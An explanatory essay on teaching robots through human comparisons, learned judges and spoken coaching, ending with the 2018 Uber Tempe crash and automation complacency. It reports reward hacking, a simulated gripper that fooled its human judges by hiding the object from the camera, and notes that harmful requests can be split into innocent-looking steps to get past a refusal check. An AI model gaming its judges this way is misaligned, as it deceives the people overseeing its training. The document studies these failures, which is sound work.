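In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours instead of scoring them, having found that comparisons were much more consistent. A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one, declares a tie or says they can't tell. The algorithm uses these choices to learn a reward function $\hat{r}$, a neural network that assigns a number to every step. The robot then practises with this reward as it would with any other.

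The algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. It assumes that the appeal of a clip depends on its summed reward, $R = \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t,a_t)$, and that the chance of choosing a clip is proportional to $e^{R}$:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_1}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Chess ratings use a similar rule to predict who will win a game.

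Training adjusts $\hat{r}$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$L(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mu_1 \log P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) + \mu_2 \log P(\text{clip 2 preferred})\Big]$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The algorithm discards pairs that the person could not judge. In the example above, choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing the second adds 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the network more.

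People choose between clips without marking the moment that decided their choice. But if they keep rejecting clips in which the robot lands on its back, whatever else happens in them, the network can lower its training loss by giving those landings a low reward.

People also press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This turns a predicted probability $P$ into $0.9P + 0.05$, so the 73% becomes 71% and no prediction can exceed 95%. If a person picks the wrong option in a pair whose reward sums differ by 10, the mistake adds 10 to the loss without this allowance for error but only 3 with it. Training is therefore less likely to distort the reward to fit the mistake.

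On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better than scores, even when a program supplied both without error. This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes exact scores hard to predict.

### Choosing the clips while the robot learns

Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot practises, and the algorithm updates the policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of clips from this practice and sends them to a person.
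3. The algorithm retrains the reward network on the comparisons collected so far.

To pick the pairs of behaviours, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons. They considered ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people those on which the networks disagreed most. Disagreement was only a rough guide to which pairs were useful, and in some tasks random pairs worked better.

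Asking people for comparisons throughout training mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward network learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the volleys went on without end. The blocker in Road Runner had failed for a similar reason.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

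Christiano and colleagues first tested learning from comparisons on eight simulated tasks, such as running, hopping and reaching. Each task already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner. For most tasks, the judges were contractors who had read a short description of the goal. They needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. With 700 comparisons, the learner's performance on all eight tasks was close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

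Depending on the task, people's comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as error-free comparisons from a program. On a four-legged robot, people's comparisons worked better than the program's, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. However, the human results come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the tasks.

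The backflip task had no existing reward function to recover. The one-legged Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after the researchers spent less than an hour comparing 900 pairs of clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a reward function by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

The robot practised for much longer, about 70 hours of simulated time. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips amount to 45 minutes of video, so the judges saw about 1% of what the robot did. The learned reward was used to score the rest. This is why comparisons take so little human time, but most real hopping robots would break before completing 70 hours of failed backflips.

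### The gripper that only seemed to hold the object

*Reward hacking* occurs when a learner earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It fooled the human evaluators by moving its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

The evaluators preferred the fake grasp, so a reward network that predicted their choices perfectly would still have rewarded it, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to judge depth. The endless volleys in Pong had a different cause. Comparing clips from later in training was enough to fix them, because anyone watching would have seen that the learner wasn't scoring.

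A reward written by an engineer can also favour the wrong behaviour, and a human judge may notice when it does. For instance, a standard simulated walking robot can earn the maximum score while using only one of its two legs. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both.

### How PEBBLE asks fewer questions

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on the 2017 results. When the results came out, DeepMind (2017) suggested that later work could reduce the amount of feedback and let people give it in natural language. PEBBLE is an example of work on reducing the amount of feedback.

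A beginner's clips mostly show aimless twitching, and choosing between two of them teaches the reward network little. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before it asks anything. During this time the robot earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state in the robot's experience so far. The first clips people see then show a range of behaviours. After that, PEBBLE prioritises pairs for which the reward network predicts a choice close to 50:50.

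PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms because every update of the reward network makes the stored rewards obsolete. But the state, action and next state in each record remain correct, so Lee and colleagues keep the records in a replay buffer and recalculate all the rewards whenever the network changes. This allows them to use an off-policy algorithm.

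In PEBBLE's main tests, a program answered the comparison questions according to the true reward. On three simulated running and walking tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons did as well as the same algorithm trained with the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method received more comparisons but did worse than its own algorithm trained with the true reward. On a four-legged robot, both the exploration phase and the recalculated rewards improved the result.

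Hopper learned a backflip in simulation from 50 comparisons, with the researchers themselves as judges. The 2017 experiment, also in simulation, used 18 times as many. Neither experiment measured how good the flips were, so the true reduction could be smaller.

### Several judgements about each pair: Freeform Preference Learning

People often disagree with themselves about which attempt at a real task is better overall. Suppose a robot has to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people compare attempts separately on each quality they care about, such as speed, hygiene or damage.

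The person watches two complete attempts side by side and says which is better on each quality, or that they are equal. A single reward model, built on a small vision-language model, receives the video together with the name of the quality $l_k$ and learns from

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\log\sigma\Big((2y_k-1)\big(r(\tau_1\mid l_k)-r(\tau_2\mid l_k)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the attempts, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $y_k$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ on quality $l_k$ and 0 otherwise. This is the 2017 loss, applied once for each quality. Because the model reads the name as text, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same.

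The algorithm keeps the scores separate instead of combining them into one reward. It converts each score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average attempt and writes them into the robot's instruction, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". The policy, a vision-language-action model, learns to reproduce each recorded attempt given its scores. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores. The robot then makes new attempts, people compare those, and the cycle repeats. RECAP is similar but uses a single tag, either positive or negative.

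Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real arm, with about 20 attempts per task and method:

| Task | Pairs compared | Cloning of demonstrations and successful attempts | One overall preference | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 295 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 29% | 19% | 81% |
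| Average | | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The policies trained on one overall preference had plenty of data. For three of the tasks, people watched several times as many pairs for them as for the freeform method, so that the number of judgements was about the same. Matching that number would have taken too long for the shorts, but people still spent more time giving overall preferences for that task than giving freeform labels.

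The cube task favours the freeform method because a single overall preference cannot express which of three bowls the operator wants today. Without that task, the lead over cloning is still 33 percentage points. With so few attempts, the exact size of the gap on any one task is uncertain.

The experiment was only partly "freeform". People chose the qualities themselves for the toast task, using 41 different labels, but the researchers set them in advance for the table and cube tasks. The paper describes the shorts task both ways. During training on the shorts, attention moved from whether each fold happened at all to wrinkles and alignment. The rising standards that worried Waytowich and colleagues do less harm here, because a stricter judge can still pick the better of two attempts.

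Keeping the scores separate helped on a simulated task in which the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations contained fast movements only for the left-hand peg. When asked for both "right peg" and high speed, the policy took 253 steps, compared with about 390 for policies trained on an overall preference. It could also switch to the left-hand peg without retraining. On another simulated task, sorting two objects into boxes, the freeform method's 84% was hardly distinguishable from the 79% with an overall preference. A simplified version of RECAP reached 17% there, because the data contained few complete successes.

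Each answer took a little over half as long as a single overall judgement, because a person watches the videos once and then answers several questions about them. At that rate, though, answering five questions about a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall judgement.

Some of the gain was in how carefully the robot handled the plates. Policies trained only on success put the plates in the right places but often dropped them, which an overall success label does not penalise.

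### Replacing the judge with a vision-language model

A few hundred comparisons per task add up if a robot has to learn many tasks. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps PEBBLE's learning algorithm but replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. The model receives two camera images and a one-line goal. It describes how well each image meets the goal, then names the better one or reports no difference, in which case the algorithm discards the pair.

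Across seven simulated tasks, the model's comparisons were right more often than wrong, and they were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. On six of the tasks, the robot did at least as well learning from these comparisons as from ones calculated from the benchmark's own reward. The exception was folding a cloth diagonally, where Gemini Pro's comparisons were so inaccurate that the researchers switched to GPT-4V. On every task, asking the models for a comparison worked better than asking for a score from 0 to 1.

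For three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images so that the model would focus on the object. This would also prevent the gripper from hiding the object from the camera, but on a real robot, software would have to remove the arm from every image. Still images can also miss how the robot behaved, since a plate that it set down gently looks the same afterwards as one that it dropped without breaking.

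In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had models score videos of whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so the researchers created artificial failures by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot had not followed. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure when paired with an instruction to clean the pot. Without these failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

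The RoboReward paper compared 22 models on 2,831 videos with labels that people had checked. Its larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. The general models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. Errors also varied across robots, and RoboReward 8B was off by an average of 1.4 points on videos from one two-armed robot.

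The researchers then used three judges to train a real arm, with 20 test attempts for each result:

| Judge during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Replacing the person with a model saved relatively little work. Training took 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts. That effort may be worthwhile for 25 more successes in every hundred attempts on the monkey task. The model is more useful if a robot practises day and night, or on many tasks at once.

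Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained their judges without human ratings. They assumed that later frames in videos of successful tasks show more progress than earlier ones. They trained three judges from the same 8-billion-parameter model: one compares two frames, one estimates progress from 0 to 1, and one decides whether the task is complete.

The training barely improved the completion judge, which was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original model. The progress judge came within 0.2 of the target value in 51% of cases, up from 42%. The target is only the share of the video that has passed, so a demonstrator's pause counts as progress.

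On two kinds of real robot, the researchers recorded 60 attempts per task, let the model estimate the progress in each, and retrained the policy mainly on the attempts with high estimates. The table shows how often the robot then succeeded in 60 trials:

| Task | Before | Original model as judge | Trained progress judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stacking a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
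| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pulling a tissue out of a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The original model did best on the tissue task but made the robot much worse at opening a drawer. Success on one task is therefore little evidence that a judge will work on another, so someone still has to test the robot afterwards.

In simulation, Wu and colleagues used the judges while the robot practised. The progress judge raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%, and the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Success was 53.4% with RoboReward 8B, but Lee and colleagues had designed that model to score finished attempts, not moments within them. Each judge had only one training run, so differences of a few points could be chance.

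None of these models removes the risk of reward hacking. A gripper that hides an object from the camera can mislead a model as easily as a person, and a learner that practises for hours has many chances to find an error that the judge makes consistently. OpenAI's researchers could see from the robot's behaviour that something was wrong and change the image shown to the people judging it. If a model does all the judging, a person needs to check some of the highest-scoring attempts.

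### Judging only after the harm is done

People who compare recordings don't have to be near the robot. They can work in another building a day later and replay any moment they are unsure about. By contrast, a safety driver has to react within a fraction of a second, and a person who puts parts back between attempts has to reach into the robot's workspace.

People who only compare behaviours cannot prevent bad ones. In the table-setting task, people could teach the robot to be careful with plates because it had already dropped some. Each drop gave them a useful example. This is acceptable with sturdy plates and a slow arm, but people should not have to wait for bad examples when the robot is handing someone a knife.

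Giving damage a low score does not forbid it either. If the reward adds all the scores together, enough speed can outweigh an occasional broken plate. Freeform preferences keep the scores separate, and the operator can ask for as little damage as possible. The policy then imitates the most careful attempts in its data, but nothing blocks a careless movement when it occurs. The Pong experiment showed that even a large penalty does not replace blocking.

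The bad examples do no harm if they come from a simulator, as in the backflip and all of PEBBLE's experiments. They can also come from a learned predictive model, as in Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, once the model has been trained on enough careful exploration. Both approaches work only to the extent that the simulated behaviour resembles the real robot's.

A robot that practises on real hardware would need force limits, a fenced-off workspace or a supervisor with a stop button to protect it and the people around it during the practice that the judges never see.

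## Teaching and commanding by language: π0.7

A person can use words to direct a robot while it works, without steering it, whereas people who compare recordings can judge it only after it has acted. Physical Intelligence designed π0.7, the successor to the model in the Ethernet and espresso experiments, to take such directions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single general model that people can talk through tasks for which nobody collected demonstrations.

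### From a request to a movement

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters. Two other networks prepare its input:

| Layer | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | The request, the camera images and the instructions so far | The next sub-task instruction |
| World model | The sub-task instruction, the camera images and the tags | Goal images |
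| VLA | All of the above, with up to six seconds of earlier images | The next 50 movement commands |

Suppose someone asks the robot to clean the kitchen. The high-level policy might start with the instruction "open the fridge door". This doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so the world model, an image generator, draws what the robot's cameras should see once the door is open. The VLA then works out movements that lead from the current view to the drawn one. The world model draws new images whenever the instruction changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

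The tags describe how well to do the job. One gives the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, another rates its quality from 1 to 5, and a third marks whether the robot is making a mistake. During training, the tags describe each recorded attempt. When the robot is in use, the operator always asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only 15% of the recorded attempts exceeded.

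The tags let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them. Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human recordings, or all of them, with and without tags. The models with tags kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the extra data could make the models without tags perform worse.

Ai and colleagues also left out parts of the input at random during training, so the VLA can work when some are missing. Goal images appear in only a quarter of the examples, because they make the right movement much easier to predict. A person can also give the VLA its instructions in place of the high-level policy.

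### Talking a robot through an air fryer

In *language coaching*, a person does the high-level policy's job. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, describes a robot that had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. When it got only the overall request, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. A coach then talked it through the steps, which Ai and colleagues list:

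1. Take hold of the air fryer's handle with the left hand.
2. Open the air fryer with the same hand.
3. Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand.
4. Put it into the air fryer.
5. Close the air fryer.

The robot did much better with coaching. Ai and colleagues also coached it through emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. The older models π0.5 and π0.6 did very badly with the same kind of coaching, because they could not follow the instructions well enough. Goal images improved π0.7's results further.

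These results measure progress rather than complete successes. Loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the door, so a robot that does everything except close the door still scores 75%. The paper shows the coaching results as bars without exact values. It reports success rates of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks.

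News coverage reports a more dramatic improvement on the air fryer task, from 5% to 95% success. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* attributes the figures to Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, who said that an early experiment had a 5% success rate and that the team then spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task to the model. The rise therefore came from better wording, not further training, and the figures do not compare a coached robot with an uncoached one. Neither figure appears in the paper or the announcement, and Shi did not give the number of attempts. If the figures are roughly right, a coach needs to learn how to explain tasks to a robot, even without being able to steer it.

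### Training the robot to coach itself

A coaching session leaves a record of what the robot saw and what the coach told it to do next. For each new task, Ai and colleagues trained a copy of π0.7 on these records to act as a high-level policy, without anyone having to steer the robot. The policy learns to predict the coach's next instruction from the camera images, the request and the instructions so far.

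The researchers tried this on five tasks: the three with kitchen appliances, scooping rice into a cooker, and moving a plate of food from a microwave to a fridge. Working alone, the robot scored about as well as it had with a live coach. Physical Intelligence says only that it coached the robot "multiple times", so it is unclear how much human time each task took.

This procedure resembles DAgger, but the coach labels each situation with a short instruction instead of motor commands, which is much easier. If the robot fumbles the handle, the coach can tell it to try again, and the record then contains an example of how to recover.

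However, the coach can only choose among things the VLA can already do. If the gripper keeps slipping off the handle, the coach can suggest holding it elsewhere, but an operator has to take over the controls to show the robot how.

### How new was the air fryer?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, and some material in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company says these look quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the DROID clip an arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to the sweet potato task.

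Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the user benefits whether or not a task is new. That is fair with regard to demonstrations, since the coach did not have to record any. But a user who wants to coach a robot through another appliance needs to know whether the coaching will work, and that may depend on a forgotten clip of a bottle in the training data. Shi told reporters that it is very hard to tell where the model will succeed or fail.

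Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in April 2026 that π0.7 could not make toast from a single request but usually managed when someone walked it through the steps. In October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers, who adapt them by uploading data and fine-tuning (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

### Imitation, with reinforcement learning in the data

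π0.7 learns by imitation. Its training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and the rest of the input:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is a short stretch of movement, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot has recently observed, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains the instructions, goal images and tags. There is no reward or critic. The high-level policy also learns by imitation, from the coach's words.

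Some of the recordings π0.7 learned from are attempts that the π\*0.6 specialists made while being trained with RECAP, a reinforcement learning method. π0.7 learned to reproduce the better attempts. On laundry, espresso and box assembly, this one general model succeeded about as often as the separate specialists, and it completed more boxes and more of the difficult laundry per hour.

When Ai and colleagues removed all attempts that robots had made on their own, π0.7 did significantly worse on all of these tasks, mostly because it was slower. Removing the tags also made it perform worse. But the removed attempts came from many models, not just those trained by reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

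RECAP tags every action, whereas π0.7's speed and quality tags apply to a whole attempt. People mark mistakes by hand, so an early error whose effects appear later gets a mistake tag only if someone notices it. π0.7 succeeds less often on unfamiliar tasks, and Ai and colleagues suggest it could learn them from more detailed coaching or from practice by reinforcement learning.

Robots can also transfer a skill learned by imitation from one body to another. π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that are awkward to steer, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded about 80% of the time, as did ten of the company's most experienced operators on their first attempts at folding shirts with those arms. The operators would probably have improved with a little practice, but the comparison suggests that people can sometimes record demonstrations on whichever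 robot is easiest to steer.

### Earlier robots that took instructions

The layered design goes back to SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their robot had a fixed list of skills. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the request, a value function estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position, and the robot performed the skill with the highest product of the two. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in sight. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, for a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The value functions were learned through reinforcement learning, so it directly influenced which skill the robot chose.

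SayCan could do only what was on its list. In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, which Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. RT-2 is a large language model that also processes images, and Google trained it to produce robot actions directly, so an instruction no longer had to match an item on a list.

Language coaching grew out of *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), in which a person could interrupt the high-level policy with a spoken correction that the low-level policy carried out at once. The researchers then retrained the high-level policy on these corrections. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model as the high-level policy, which could interpret open-ended requests and objections such as "that's not trash". With π0.7, people can coach a robot through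 a whole unfamiliar task instead of just correcting it on a familiar one.

### Saying why: QuickLAP

Words can also explain a correction. If a driver steers away from a traffic cone and towards a puddle, the steering alone does not show whether the driver wants to avoid cones or drive through puddles. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets the driver say something like "Stay far from the cones!" while steering.

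QuickLAP assumes that the person's reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)$$

Each $\Phi_i$ measures one feature of the path, such as its distance from cones, and the weight $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature. A physical correction changes each feature by $\Delta\Phi_i$. An earlier method adjusts every weight in proportion to this change, so if swerving around a cone brings the car closer to a puddle, the car also learns to prefer paths near puddles.

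QuickLAP calls a language model twice. The first call identifies the features that the remark is about. The second proposes a change $\mu_i$ to each weight and says how confident it is. The algorithm then combines the remark with the steering:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model's confidence is high. $\Lambda_i$ is large for features unrelated to the remark, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

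Suppose the swerve takes the car 0.5 units further from the cone and 0.5 units closer to the puddle. With steering alone and a step size of 1, the weight on distance from cones rises by 0.5 and the weight on distance from puddles falls by 0.5. If the driver also mentions cones, and the language model outputs a change of 2 with high confidence ($\sigma^2 = 0.1$, $\Lambda = 1$), the cone weight rises by (0.05 + 2)/1.1, or about 1.9. For the puddle, which the driver did not mention, the model outputs no change with low confidence ($\sigma^2 = 10$, $\Lambda = 100$), so the puddle weight falls by only 5/1001, or about 0.005.

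If the driver just shouts "Stay away!", the language model may mark both features as relevant, but with less confidence. The steering then has more influence.

Abi Nader and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones in a driving simulator; an error of 0 means a perfect match. In a scene with one cone and one puddle, the average error was 0.59 from steering alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. Using the remark only to select the relevant features gave 0.30. In the most crowded scene, however, a version that learned only from the language model's proposals did about as well as the full method (0.20 and 0.21). The language model's input already included how the steering had changed the features, so learning from the steering separately may have added little.

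The combination looked more useful when real people did the teaching. Fifteen non-experts taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone, and the full method produced smaller errors than either steering or language alone. Participants also ranked it highest. This is modest evidence, because there were only 15 participants and most of the several comparisons were only just statistically significant. Participants did not find the full method significantly easier to use than steering alone, perhaps because they had to talk and steer at the same time.

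QuickLAP belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from human behaviour. The car then plans a path that maximises the inferred reward, without trial and error. But the car can weigh only the features on its list, so if the list leaves out cyclists, remarks about them won't help.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people change the list of features by talking. When someone tells a coffee-carrying robot not to spill on a laptop, a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to all electronics, and removes features that no longer matter. Broadening is useful because people rarely name every object they have in mind. On a test that required broadening, a method that could only add features earned a reward 59% of the way from the worst possible to the best.

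### When a warning comes too late

Speaking to a robot requires only a microphone, and the speaker can stay out of the robot's reach. But speech is a slow way to prevent accidents. In the QuickLAP studies, recording a remark took about one second, transcribing it took one to two more, and each of the two calls to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. The total delay is 2.8 to 6 seconds, during which an arm moving at 20 cm per second travels between 56 cm and 1.2 m. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that optimisation could reduce the delay to less than a second, but the person also needs time to notice the danger and decide what to say.

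π0.7 adds a delay of its own. It carries out 15 or 25 movement commands from each batch before it switches to the next, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second. A new instruction can therefore arrive just after the robot has committed itself to the next half-second of movement.

The delay did little harm in QuickLAP because the driver had already steered the car away from the cone by hand, and the driver's words only affected what the car learned. People could supervise other robots in the same way, by pressing a stop button or taking over in an emergency and explaining afterwards.

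Warnings are also often vague. For a robot holding a cup of coffee, "be careful" could mean to slow down, to hold the cup upright or to keep away from the laptop. Asking π0.7 for an attempt without mistakes does not convey such warnings either, because a mistake in its training data means something like a failed grasp or the wrong sub-task. A robot could hand a hot pan to a child without making that kind of mistake.

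Some protection has to work whether or not the robot understands. When π0.7 sliced a zucchini, its knife was on a lanyard.

### Obedience and refusal

A safety instruction only works if the robot follows it. Ai and colleagues tested whether robots would follow instructions that contradict their habits. In the training data, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, older models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. Reversing another habit, by moving food from the microwave to the fridge, worked well only with goal images.

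This result has both good and bad implications for safety. A robot that follows its habits instead of instructions may also ignore "keep the knife away from the edge of the table", so better obedience makes such instructions more useful. But the more obedient robot also threw plates in the rubbish because someone told it to. Ai and colleagues did not test whether π0.7 would refuse a harmful request.

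Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether the models that direct robots can recognise such requests. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate undesirable situations, and compared the models' judgements with people's. They also gave the models a "constitution", a set of written rules like the one in AutoRT, Google's earlier system for running a fleet of robots. The highest agreement with people was 84.3%, achieved with rules that a model had generated.

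A later version of the benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous. It also tests whether a model respects limits the operator has stated for a particular robot. These abilities are separate, so a model may correctly label a box as too heavy for a person to lift but fail to apply the lower limit of its own gripper.

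Benchmarks of this kind test judgement, which is mainly the upper layer's job in a layered robot. The upper layer may correctly approve "put the cup on the table", but the VLA may still spill coffee on someone's hand while doing it. A person can also divide a harmful request into steps that look harmless. For example, "pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the bowl" are ordinary kitchen instructions, but following them could be dangerous if the bottle contains bleach.

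Language coaching makes this harder to catch, because the coach replaces the high-level policy and instructs the VLA directly. If only the high-level policy can refuse instructions, the coach's instructions skip that check. A safeguard would have to check every instruction, from any source, before it reaches the VLA, and would need information about what the robot is holding.

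## How well people supervise: the 2018 Tempe crash and robot fleets

Vetoes, takeovers and spoken warnings all depend on a person noticing danger in time. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car and the driver did.

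### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
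| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Switched to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched to "other", partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Switched to "bicycle", in the car's path; recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second | Looking down |
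| 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began steering |
| 0 | Hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman early but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road.

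Two kinds of automatic braking might have helped. One was Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's car turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

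Uber had also limited its software's braking. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, the software waited one second before braking hard, so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not warn the driver when this second began. If the strongest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision after that second, it only slowed the car gently. The car therefore depended on the driver to brake in the most serious emergencies.

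### Why the driver did not react in time

The driver was streaming a television show on the phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. One look down, about 23 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond; this driver had about one second. At that speed, the car covered about 19 metres in a second and needed about 20 metres to stop under full braking, even with an instant reaction.

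The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. Other contributing factors were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

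Researchers have found automation complacency in settings including simulated industrial control rooms and air traffic control. People detect automation failures less reliably when the failures are rare, and the NTSB concluded from this research that people are very poor at watching for them. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times with the software in control. A robot that improves during training needs help less often, which makes its supervisor's job harder.

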